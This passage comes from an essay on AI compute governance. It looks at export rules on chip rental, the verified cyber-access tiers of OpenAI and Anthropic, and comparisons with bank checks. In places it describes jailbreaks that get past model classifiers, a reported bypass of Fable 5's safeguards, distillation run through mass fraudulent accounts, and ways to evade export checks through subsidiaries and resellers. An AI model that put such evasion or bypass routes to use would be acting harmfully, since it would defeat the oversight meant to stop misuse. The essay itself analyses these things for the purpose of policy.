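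The rule applies to the amount of capacity a customer rents, regardless of how long the customer rents it. A customer that rents 800 H100s for one afternoon exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for three years does not, although it could perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP at the same utilisation, more than the estimate for GPT-4. Egan and Heim's running total would flag only the second customer. However, a supplier can apply a capacity limit before anyone has used the chips, which a licence requires.

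BIS set the threshold in TPP, so it allows fewer chips as chips improve. Nvidia's B200, the generation after the H100, has a TPP of roughly 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold. Inflation tightened Nigeria's caps on bank accounts in a similar way by reducing the value of the naira. BIS would have to raise the threshold from time to time to keep allowing the same number of chips.

### Whether renting out a chip is an export

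In January 2009, BIS advised that supplying computing capacity is not an export, because the user receives no goods, software or technology. It confirmed this advice in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Cloud companies relied on the advice for years.

BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. Critics can fairly ask why BIS wanted a new law if it already had the power. BIS may not have been the main force behind the rule, which it announced as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within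 the government.

The best defence of the rule is that it regulates chips, not the rental service. Refusing to ship something because of what the buyer will do with it is ordinary export control, and the regulations already treat a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer. This argument is strong for new shipments but weaker for a chip that has been in a Malaysian data centre for two years, where the only change is who logs in. Even so, few operators will want to contest this in court while they depend on American suppliers for more chips.

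Because the rule applies to exports, it seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips an Ohio data centre bought in the United States. The 2024 proposal would at least have required the data centre to identify that customer.

A second dispute is over what the earlier rules required. BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already required a licence to export chips for a data centre if a restricted company would be its "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning that the company would use more than half of the computing power. BIS asks companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable, and the National Law Review commentary mocks the idea that the ban had existed all along.

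BIS's reading has some basis in the 2023 rule, because chips in a data centre that exists to serve one Chinese company are arguably "for" that company, which is the word the rule uses. But BIS gave a different impression in May 2025. According to Mondaq, it warned that supplying chips to cloud companies that train models for Chinese customers was a red flag for weapons or military intelligence uses. That would be an odd warning to give about something that already needed a licence in every large case, so a company that read it and kept renting to an online retailer has a reasonable excuse.

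### Supercomputing centres and India's record-keeping order

Public supercomputing centres have checked remote users for decades, and they also review the proposed work, which the export rule doesn't cover. To use one of the US Department of Energy's largest machines, a research team submits a proposal for expert review. In the department's main programme, teams apply by June for computing that starts the following January. The centre then confirms who each team member is and where they work, and gives them a personal account that they may not share. The department's laboratories also record each user's citizenship and review foreign nationals further.

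The centre therefore knows what the computing is for and who logs in. If a foreign sponsor's engineers joined a university project, the centre would have their names. A company that rents chips from a commercial provider usually identifies itself and perhaps its owners, but any number of employees can then use the account.

Much of this would not transfer to the commercial cloud, where customers expect machines within minutes. A centre gives free computing to several thousand scientists and can make them wait half a year. But an order for more than 760 chips rarely has to be filled within minutes, and a customer that large could list the engineers who will have logins. The list would not show who gives them instructions, but the provider could compare it with what the company says about itself.

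In April 2022 India's computer emergency response team ordered data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual servers and virtual private networks to keep records of all their customers for at least five years after the customer leaves. The records include validated names, addresses and telephone numbers, the dates of hire, the IP addresses used, the reason for hiring the service and the customer's "ownership pattern". The government gave companies until September 2022 to comply with the validation requirements.

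The order has no threshold and no list of forbidden countries, and providers don't routinely report their customers to anyone. It helps investigators trace someone after an attack but doesn't help providers decide whom to refuse. Several private network companies, including ExpressVPN and NordVPN, whose customers pay them not to keep such records, removed their servers from India within months. Foreign customers could still reach Indian websites through servers elsewhere, so the order probably had the least effect on the people with the most to hide. A company that needs thousands of linked chips has fewer alternatives.

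### A Singapore subsidiary behind a reseller

Suppose a company headquartered in Shenzhen owns a subsidiary in Singapore with 30 employees. The subsidiary rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days from a Japanese reseller, which leases them from a data centre in Malaysia. The rental costs $5.4 million at the assumed price.

The supplier would have needed a licence to sell the subsidiary even one of these chips, because the ultimate parent is Chinese. This control doesn't apply to renting up to 12 million TPP, but 1,000 chips come to 15.8 million. The reseller makes no legal difference, since BIS covers indirect access and National Law Review confirms that this includes access through an intermediary.

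The data centre's customer is the reseller, a Japanese company with a Japanese parent, so an ownership check on it finds nothing wrong, while the Singapore subsidiary's name is in the reseller's files. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that suppliers and operators may now need to know who their customers' customers are, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information.

The name is most likely to come out when the data centre orders more chips. Its supplier asks about its customers, and the data centre asks the reseller. If the reseller refuses, to protect its customer list, the data centre cannot give a full answer and the supplier has to hold the shipment. BIS can ask as well, because new chips for Malaysia now need a licence unless the company receiving them is American. A data centre that has all the chips it wants still needs a licence if it is aware of a high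 probability that a restricted company is behind the rental, but it is under much less pressure to find out.

Other schemes would treat the same rental differently. At 40% utilisation, the job amounts to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, so it would not have triggered Egan and Heim's checks. Under the 2024 proposal, the reseller would have had to identify the subsidiary's owners, but only if it was reselling an American company's service. If the data centre were in India, it would have to record its customer's ownership and purpose, but that customer is the reseller, not the subsidiary.

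A provider that traces only the subsidiary's parent would miss work done for an unrelated Chinese company. Suppose the subsidiary belonged to a Singaporean family, had no Chinese shareholders, and trained a model on commission for a laboratory in Beijing. Katten and Jones Day both explain that the rule would still apply, because the computing is for the laboratory. To detect this, the provider would have to ask who receives the model.

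The Shenzhen company could also move its own headquarters. Its founders might set up a parent company in Singapore, transfer their shares to it and relocate the chief executive, while most of the engineers stay in Shenzhen. The data centre's file should then show Chinese owners, but the licence requirement depends on where the company has its headquarters. A company register would place the headquarters in Singapore, but someone who checked where the managers meet and who approves the budget might conclude that it is in Shenzhen.

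## Verified access to restricted AI models

The Shenzhen company could also benefit from American chips without renting any, by paying to use an American developer's AI model. It would send a prompt (a question or instruction), and the developer would run the model on machines it controls and send back text or code, without ever giving the company the model itself.

A compute provider normally cannot read its customers' code, so it has to judge them by who they are and how many chips they use. A model developer's systems process every prompt and answer, and can refuse individual requests. The developer may therefore have less need to know who its customers are, and for everyday use it often asks for little more than contact and payment details.

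### Why the text of a request is not enough

A hospital's engineer and a criminal planning to extort the hospital might both give an AI model the code for the hospital's appointment software and ask it, perhaps in identical words, to find security flaws. Security specialists call such work "dual-use" because it can help both defenders and attackers.

Developers screen these requests with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous prompts and answers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets its classifiers to block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The margin makes the system harder to defeat with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past a model's safeguards, but it also frustrates honest users. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked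 one reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases and, as a result, flagged more routine coding and debugging.

A developer that looks only at the text of a request has to choose between helping some attackers and refusing many defenders. If it also knows who is asking, it can relax the classifiers for a verified security team and keep them strict for everyone else. Anthropic did a simple version of this with a single model, which it released to the public as Claude Fable 5 with strong safeguards and to a small number of partners as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. The partners belonged to Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had launched in April, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

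These access tiers work like a bank's, except that customers who pass more checks get fewer refusals instead of a higher deposit limit.

### OpenAI's organisation check and Daybreak

OpenAI began with a light check called Verified Organization, introduced in April 2025 for companies that use its models through its API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model. Someone at the organisation had to show a government-issued ID from a country that the API supports. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days and that some organisations would not qualify. Singh (2025) reports that OpenAI wanted to reduce unsafe use of its models.

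The 90-day rule makes it hard to verify fake organisations in bulk. One person can verify only four or five a year, so someone who wants 1,000 at once needs documents from 1,000 people. The check establishes only who held the ID, whereas a bank would also ask who owns the company. Passing doesn't guarantee access to every model, because some require a separate review, according to OpenAI's help centre.

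The company's cybersecurity programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, goes further and is now part of a product suite called Daybreak. According to OpenAI, it has two tiers above the standard service. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for controlled research into vulnerabilities and authorised security assessments, in which a team attacks a system with its owner's permission. OpenAI limits Red to businesses and other organisations, though it may make exceptions for a few individuals.

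The access each tier gives depends on the model. In late November 2026, Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only Red reduced them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. All Red organisations could use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model. GPT-6 Cyber required further approval, and requests had to come from approved internet addresses. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue, so a capability may start in the highest tier and move down.

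Individuals who apply for Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. They prove their identity through Persona, a company that checks identity documents for other businesses. OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations describe their security team and the work they want to do. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a large contract doesn't guarantee approval.

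Since September 2026, individual members have also needed a physical security key. This small device stores a secret code and uses it to answer a new challenge at each login, so a thief who has only the password cannot get in. Biometric Update gives 1 September as the starting date, while OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys* reports that OpenAI had already announced a stricter account-security setting, starting 1 June, for individuals using its most permissive models.

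A login credential stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count as a key, because the owner could copy it to another device. The key must also prove its model when the member registers it. Members who no longer have a qualifying key on their account can lose their approval and then have to verify their identity again. A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, so it makes sense to protect its login more heavily.

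Even an approved customer gets the normal safeguards unless someone switches Daybreak on for a request. A team can therefore use the looser safeguards for one investigation and the normal ones for everything else.

### Anthropic's three levels

Anthropic also uses Persona. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, it asks users for a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie. It may ask when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine account checks. In mid-2026 Anthropic did not accept digital IDs, so a European with an identity wallet that could share a single fact would still have had to photograph a whole document.

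Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level until October 2026. It now has three (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*). Every level includes the same models, and the level determines which security work the classifiers should let through.

Defense Access is open to individuals as well as organisations. Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff carry out authorised attacks, and covers up to 75 people. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks, and covers up to 25 people. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access. Anthropic prohibits some activities at every level, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

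A testing firm can support its Red Team application with a recognised accreditation or full membership of an international association of incident-response teams. A recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a vulnerability is also enough. The credit shows skill but is weak evidence of the firm's intentions, since a capable criminal would have the same skill. It deters misuse to some extent, because the firm applies under its own name and would lose its reputation if Anthropic caught it misusing the model.

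Applicants must also attest to their security controls, which at the Red Team level include staff background checks, organisation-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. Anthropic seems to rely largely on the applicant's word for what happens inside the organisation.

| Level | Evidence asked | Capability opened | Monitoring | Grounds for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals: ID check, paid plan and hardware key. Organisations: details of the team and its defensive work | Fewer refusals on some models for defensive work | Some automatic blocks remain; no automatic exemption from data retention | Individuals: lapsed plan or login security. Everyone: breach of OpenAI's policies |
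| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations only: review of identity, risk and intended use | Fewer refusals on the newest models; specialised cyber models | As for Blue, with approved internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber | Breach of policies, including use without the system owner's permission |
| Anthropic Defense | ID or business check, description of work, attested login controls | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Data retention by default, with human review of automated flags | Activity that breaks Anthropic's policies; serving customers without approval |
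| Anthropic Red Team | Also a testing record and stricter attested controls | Authorised attacks and the writing of exploits, which are programs that use a vulnerability | As for Defense, with a cap of 75 users | As for Defense; access also stops while users exceed the cap |
| Anthropic Specialized | Also authority to test critical systems and a reason Red Team is not enough | Attack tests on critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques | As for Defense, with a cap of 25 users | As for Red Team |

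Suppose clients hire a company in Lisbon to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. It has 12 staff, has traded for three years, and has no accreditation or CVE credit. It could apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access as a smaller firm, which requires a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months.

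Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but it says high demand is slowing Red Team reviews. Firms waiting for a Red Team decision get Defense Access in the meantime if they qualify for it. Approval for either level covers only a firm's own systems. Because the Lisbon firm's business is testing other people's systems, it needs a separate approval for its service, and that takes about a week. Its clients can then receive finished reports, but they can't prompt the model or see its raw answers.

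OpenAI seems to require only one approval here, because it allows the firm to test systems whose owners have explicitly authorised the tests. It too bars the firm from letting clients use Daybreak. Both companies still depend on the Lisbon firm to confirm that its client owns the system. A client who hires the firm to attack a rival's network might never appear in either company's records.

### The order to exclude foreign nationals

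On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both models. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company received it at 5.21 p.m. and had to comply immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

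Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The order applied to people inside the United States through the concept of a "deemed export", under which giving a foreigner access to controlled technology in Boston counts as exporting it to that person's country.

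Officials acted after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic, which had a stake in the outcome, argued that less capable models, including competitors', could find the same vulnerabilities. It published a list of the models it had tested, which outsiders could check. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said licences were no longer needed, even for deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

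Access tiers can use only the attributes a service has collected. Anthropic held various facts about its customers, but few established nationality.

| What a service may hold | What it shows | Why it doesn't settle nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Roughly where the connection comes from | A French engineer in Boston appears to be American |
| Payment card | Often the country of the bank | Foreign residents have local bank accounts |
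| Driving licence | Name, age and usually address | American states issue licences to foreign residents |
| Passport | One nationality | The holder may have another |
| Company registration | Where the company is incorporated | It doesn't cover the employees |

Anthropic's ordinary ID check would not have established users' nationality, because a user can pass it with a driving licence. The same is true of the October programme. If the government repeated the June order, Defense Access could still include people whose identity Anthropic had verified but whose nationality it did not know.

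Collecting the missing attribute after such an order would take a long time. Roughly half of Americans have no passport, so many would need to find a birth certificate or similar record. Even with the right document, about 10.5% of genuine applicants would fail a check that performed only as well as the best one in the US government's study.

Corporate customers are harder to verify because many people can share one account. If a bank's internal tool sends Claude requests from 300 employees under one account, Anthropic sees only one customer. Greenberg Traurig warns that companies may have to identify every tool and automated agent that passes requests to a controlled model, and the nationality of the people behind them. Verification is also easier in one way, because American employers already record each new employee's citizenship or immigration status. A company could use those records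 to certify which staff may log in, much as a university's research office could certify who has access to a laboratory's chips.

Asking every user for their nationality in advance would let a service comply with the next order more precisely. It would also create a record of the nationality of a very large number of people, in response to a control that lasted 18 days, and the next order might concern residence, employer or ownership instead. Asking in advance seems reasonable for the few hundred or few thousand people who get the least restricted models, but not for the public, at least until people can use an official app to prove a single attribute and services accept that proof.

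Location is easier to use because a service can estimate it at every connection. OpenAI lists the countries where it supports its API and may block accounts that use it elsewhere. Its organisation check combines location with documents in a confusing way. A Russian developer living in Berlin, for example, is in a supported country but may have no document from one. In a discussion on OpenAI's forum, *Organization Verification Policy*, users tried to work out whether someone with a Russian ID could pass, given that the API isn't supported in Russia, and the best advice was to try it.

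### Fake accounts that copied Claude

Neither company appears to publish how many people or organisations it has verified, how many it has refused, or how often verified customers have misused a model. OpenAI has acknowledged one failure, a technical problem in its verification process. It fixed the problem, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply. OpenAI called this its own error but did not say how many accounts were affected, and it is unclear whether the problem had let in people who should have failed verification. OpenAI says on its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it doesn't expect identification to prevent all misuse.

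Anthropic has disclosed much more about people outside its verified tiers than about those in them. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

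Anthropic made a larger accusation four months later, in a letter of 10 June to two US senators. It said that people linked to Qwen, the AI laboratory of the Chinese company Alibaba, had used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* puts the total at nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude.

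That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day over the 45 days. A programmer who uses Claude for work could easily exceed that, so a cap low enough to stop these accounts would also have stopped ordinary customers. The campaign becomes visible only when someone links the accounts, as with a launderer who spreads deposits over many banks. Anthropic says it linked the accounts in the February cases through internet addresses, shared payment methods and other request details, and traced some of them to particular researchers. It did so without reliable identity documents, but only after the accounts had taken millions of answers.

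After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had exploited most. The Qwen campaign began two months later with about as many accounts. It is unclear how many of them had gone through the new checks, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting fraud, so the similar number doesn't prove that the checks failed. The cybersecurity tiers would not have helped, since the copiers mostly wanted Claude's general skill at coding and reasoning, which any paying customer can use.

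All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports stricter controls on chip sales to China. None of the three companies named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the claims. Fortune (2026) asked where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins. The use of false accounts is easier to judge than the copying. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so a customer who concealed such a connection would have broken its terms whatever they did with the answers. Current US export controls don't cover copying of this kind, according to Osmonbekov (2026), so the only barrier was Anthropic's ability to recognise its customers.

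Checking every customer's identity would make such campaigns more expensive. If each identity document could be used for only one account at a time, the Qwen campaign would have needed almost 25,000 documents. Everyone who uses Claude to draft letters would also have to pass the same check.

### Objections to company-run vetting

SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that users have criticised Persona over how long it keeps data and over its investor Peter Thiel, who has also invested in Anthropic. The policy, in force since 8 July 2026, lets Anthropic request an ID, a selfie and a template of the user's facial geometry. A spokesperson said this applied to a small group whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, so that they could appeal. Anthropic says that Persona holds the images and that Anthropic doesn't copy them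 to its own systems or train models on them. These limits are useful, but the breach at AU10TIX, another identity-verification vendor, shows that keeping the images with a vendor doesn't make them safe.

A security team's record of its work may be more sensitive than a passport, since a retained conversation could describe an unpatched vulnerability in a hospital's network. Anthropic requires data retention so that it can check conversations for misuse. It exempts some organisations and plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. Individual researchers must accept retention or go without access.

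Individuals also cannot apply for Daybreak Red or for Anthropic's two upper levels, however skilled they are. At the levels open to them, refusals can be hard to correct. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, an independent developer wrote that OpenAI had rejected him on his first attempt, after the software reported success, and offered no retry. This single complaint is unverified, but it fits OpenAI's published rules, under which support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets applicants try again after seven days and can review failed ID checks.

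The companies can reply that an organisation is easier to hold responsible because it has a team leader, contracts and a reputation. Bug hunters and volunteers who maintain open-source software can still get Defense Access, and neither company requires its cyber programme for ordinary secure coding. This is a fair answer for defensive work, but a weaker one for an independent researcher who specialises in writing exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, because joining a company may be the only way to get the tools.

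Foreign applicants may be unable to fix the reason for a refusal. The early October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed an organisation's legal environment, and the risk that someone could compel it to share its access, among its grounds for refusal. A government can order an honest company to hand over its login, and no certificate or background check changes a country's laws, so a careful firm can still be refused because of where it operates. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI says only that Daybreak isn't available in every region.

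The companies also decide nearly everything themselves. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Both companies sell security products, so some of the firms they vet are competitors. They have a good safety reason to limit what those firms can offer, because a product that lets customers prompt the model freely would give unverified people the verified firm's access. But outsiders can't tell whether a company refused a competitor for that reason or to protect its own market.

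Letting companies decide who gets access has advantages. A company can close an account within minutes, while a licensing authority might take months, and it can change its criteria when a new model makes an old rule useless. It can also keep the reasons for its decisions from impostors, as NIST's guidelines recommend for identity checks. Honest applicants can still prepare, because Anthropic publicly describes much of the evidence it wants.

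The companies could still report how many applicants they refuse, by country and type, or let an outside reviewer examine disputed cases. When the government cut off Fable 5, Anthropic argued that the power to block an AI model should follow a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A security firm that loses its access could reasonably ask Anthropic for a process that meets the same standard.

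## Whether identity tiers can control access to computing power

Customer checks now apply at several points in the supply of computing power. Chip sellers ask who the buyer is, the November 2026 export rule makes data centres look behind their renters, and AI developers verify some users of their models. The checks are worth having if they keep dangerous work away from people who should not do it, or expose those people in time, without costing everyone else too much. The case for them has five premises:

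1. The harmful uses need large amounts of compute.
2. Providers can measure who uses how much.
3. A verified identity deters misuse or exposes it.
4. Evaders cannot escape by splitting their work, using intermediaries, changing supplier or owning chips.
5. The cost to honest customers is worth it.

The practicality of identity checks and the difficulty of evading them both depend on how much compute harmful work needs. If it needs an enormous amount, providers have to check only a few hundred customers, who can handle the burden. If it needs little, providers have to check almost everyone, and evaders are much harder to find.

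### How much compute a harmful use needs

The compute used to train the leading models grew about 1.5-billion-fold in 14 years, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, and for much of that period larger training runs predictably produced better models. This made the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training a convenient proxy for danger. A regulator can count FLOP before a model is finished, whereas tests of a finished model find only the dangers that the testers thought of.

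Pre-training compute, the computing power used in the first long phase of training, has become a less accurate proxy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives it as an example of a proxy that can go wrong. Regulators began by counting it, but two other uses of compute have since grown in importance. One is reinforcement learning, training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from feedback. The other is test-time compute, the computing power used for each answer, which a user can increase long after training has ended.

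A weaker model can close part of the gap with a stronger one by using more computing power when it runs. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3.2, a model anyone can download. It beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. People can also improve a model cheaply with scaffolds, software that gives it tools and divides up its work, and published scaffolds spread freely. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that distillation, the kind of copying Anthropic accused its Chinese rivals of, lets a small model inherit much of the performance of one trained with far more compute.

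Goemans and colleagues themselves give a good reply, which is that the best-known successes with scaffolds used models at or near the frontier, so the underlying model may still limit what anyone can do with it. That is a reason to keep watching the largest training runs, where new abilities first appear. But watching them does not help once an ability has reached models that people can download, and the number of people who could misuse it then grows even if frontier models stop improving.

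The premise therefore holds for only some harms. The costs below use the earlier assumptions of $2.50 per chip-hour and chips that achieve 40% of their maximum speed.

| Harmful use | Compute needed | Would checks on large customers cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a leading general model | 10^26 FLOP or more, about $170 million | Yes, if the chips are rented |
| Running a downloaded model to find software flaws | For example, 50 chips for a month, $90,000 | No |
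| Training a narrow model, such as one for toxic molecules | Far less than a general model | Probably not |
| Attacking networks from a rented server | One machine, a few dollars | No |

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) make a similar point about export controls in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. They favour stronger enforcement but concede that some of the most worrying uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not need exceptional amounts of compute.

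A threshold low enough to cover such uses would also cover many harmless ones, and researchers differ widely on where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals connected with international AI agreements, four of which set thresholds. Their thresholds for licensing or monitoring range from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP, and those for a ban range from 10^24 to 10^27. Renting enough chips for 10^22 FLOP costs about $17,000, which a university department could easily spend, while renting enough for 10^25 costs about $17 million. The choice between those two thresholds determines whether a tier covers a large part of the research world or a small number of companies.

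Any threshold also needs regular revision as training becomes more efficient. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests lowering it whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute, and notes that the European Commission can already change the EU's threshold without full parliamentary approval. These revisions would account for efficiency gains in training, but not for a user who takes an existing model and uses more compute for each answer.

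Checks on training runs cannot reach those users, so someone would have to check who may use the finished model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticizes compute laws and developers' safety frameworks for setting out what developers must do as capability rises but hardly mentioning who may obtain that capability. OpenAI's and Anthropic's cybersecurity tiers have begun to fill that gap, though only for models that stay on machines the companies control.

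### What providers can and cannot count

The premise that providers can measure compute is the firmest of the five. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing the compute each customer receives. The provider would multiply the chips' theoretical maximum by their utilisation, the share of that maximum they achieved, and check the result against the hours it billed. If it cannot measure utilisation, it can assume a default value or estimate it from the power the chips drew.

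The default utilisation rate can lead a provider to underestimate a customer's computation. A customer who rents 2 million chip-hours, on chips that perform up to 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, can perform at most 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A provider that assumes 40% utilisation records 2.9 × 10^24. If the customer's engineers reach 60%, the true figure is 4.3 × 10^24, which is 50% higher. A provider can avoid this error by first comparing the maximum with the threshold, then estimating utilisation only for customers whose maximum exceeds it. The November export rule avoids the problem because it limits capacity.

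*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that providers' existing records cover the core indicators a supervisor would need, except where customers own their chips or use several providers. Software that tries to distinguish training from other work is also less accurate when a customer trains across several providers.

Providers can learn little about a customer's purpose from billing records. Allison and Triolo point out that under the 2024 American proposal, providers would have had to rely on customers to describe how they trained and tested their models. A provider can at least notice an implausible answer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. Avellar and Grunewald give a low effectiveness rating to comparing a customer's stated use with its line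 of business, because an adversary with moderate resources could defeat this check.

Misuse of a finished model is even harder to detect. Goemans and colleagues doubt that the computing power it requires is, or will remain, unusual enough for a cloud provider to notice. A customer renting 50 chips looks like any small software company.

The other weakness is slow reporting, which can be fixed. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers report twice a year, which is not often enough to catch a run like Kestrel's in progress.

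### What bank checks have achieved

Finance has the longest record of customer checks, but the results are very poor by the most quoted measure, the share of criminal money that authorities intercept. Published estimates run from 0.1% to 1.1%, according to Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025). The 0.1% figure comes from the researcher Ronald Pol, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), who compared about $3 billion recovered a year with $3 trillion of criminal funds and more than $300 billion of compliance costs. Europol, the EU's police agency, found that European authorities provisionally seized 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1%, according to the Irish Examiner's *Europol report shows €2.4bn out of €110bn criminal assets frozen*.

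Authorities know roughly how much they seize from criminals, but the total amount laundered is largely guesswork. The most widely quoted estimate, that criminals launder 2% to 5% of the world's GDP each year, dates from 1998, according to Public Accountant's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?*. Department of Justice Canada's *Expert Panel on Emerging Crimes* records the criminologist Petrus van Duyne's remark that a company with accounts this inaccurate would soon get a visit from fraud investigators. He had searched Dutch case files for signs of great criminal fortunes and found small sums in ordinary forms.

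The interception rate depends heavily on the estimate of total criminal revenue. A later EU report, quoted in Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion*, put seizures at between 2.2% and 4.4% of criminal revenue, because estimates of that revenue ran from €92 billion to €188 billion. Both percentages imply seizures of about €4 billion, up from €2.4 billion in the earlier period. Depending on the revenue estimate, the interception rate may have doubled or not changed. Even so, no plausible correction to the total makes the rate high. If Pol's total were ten times too large, the rate would still be only 1%.

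Defenders of anti-money-laundering controls say that seizures are the wrong test. Ferwerda (2018) asked officials around the EU what the policy was for and got many answers, from fighting drug crime to complying with the FATF standards. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) argues that the controls work by making crime more expensive. A drug dealer who pays a launderer a tenth of his income has lost that money even if the police never find the rest.

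Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, reviewed the research and found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming more difficult or expensive. This weakens the defenders' case but does not refute it. Laundering may still be expensive even if its cost is not rising, and nobody knows what it would cost without controls, since every large economy has them. The review's findings about the firms that do the checking are more damaging. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), which summarises the review, regulators have fined virtually every large American and western European bank for violations, many of which involved the board, and share prices did not fall in response. Handling criminal money is often profitable, so the law relies on firms to turn away business they would like to have.

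A compute provider with a $90 million customer would have the same incentive, and probably less reason to resist it, since few providers have a supervisor that inspects their customer files.

Nazzari and Reuter do find evidence that the system helps investigators. In the United States, reports from banks and casinos often support cases against drug traffickers and people smugglers by corroborating evidence or adding detail. If the same holds for computing power, identity checks would be better at exposing misuse than at deterring it. Exposure would be less useful here, though, because police can arrest a trafficker and seize his house a year later, but nobody can recover a trained model once copies exist.

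In other respects, compute is easier to control than money, because there are far fewer large providers than banks, and a large training run takes weeks while laundering can take minutes.

### What it costs to look like someone else

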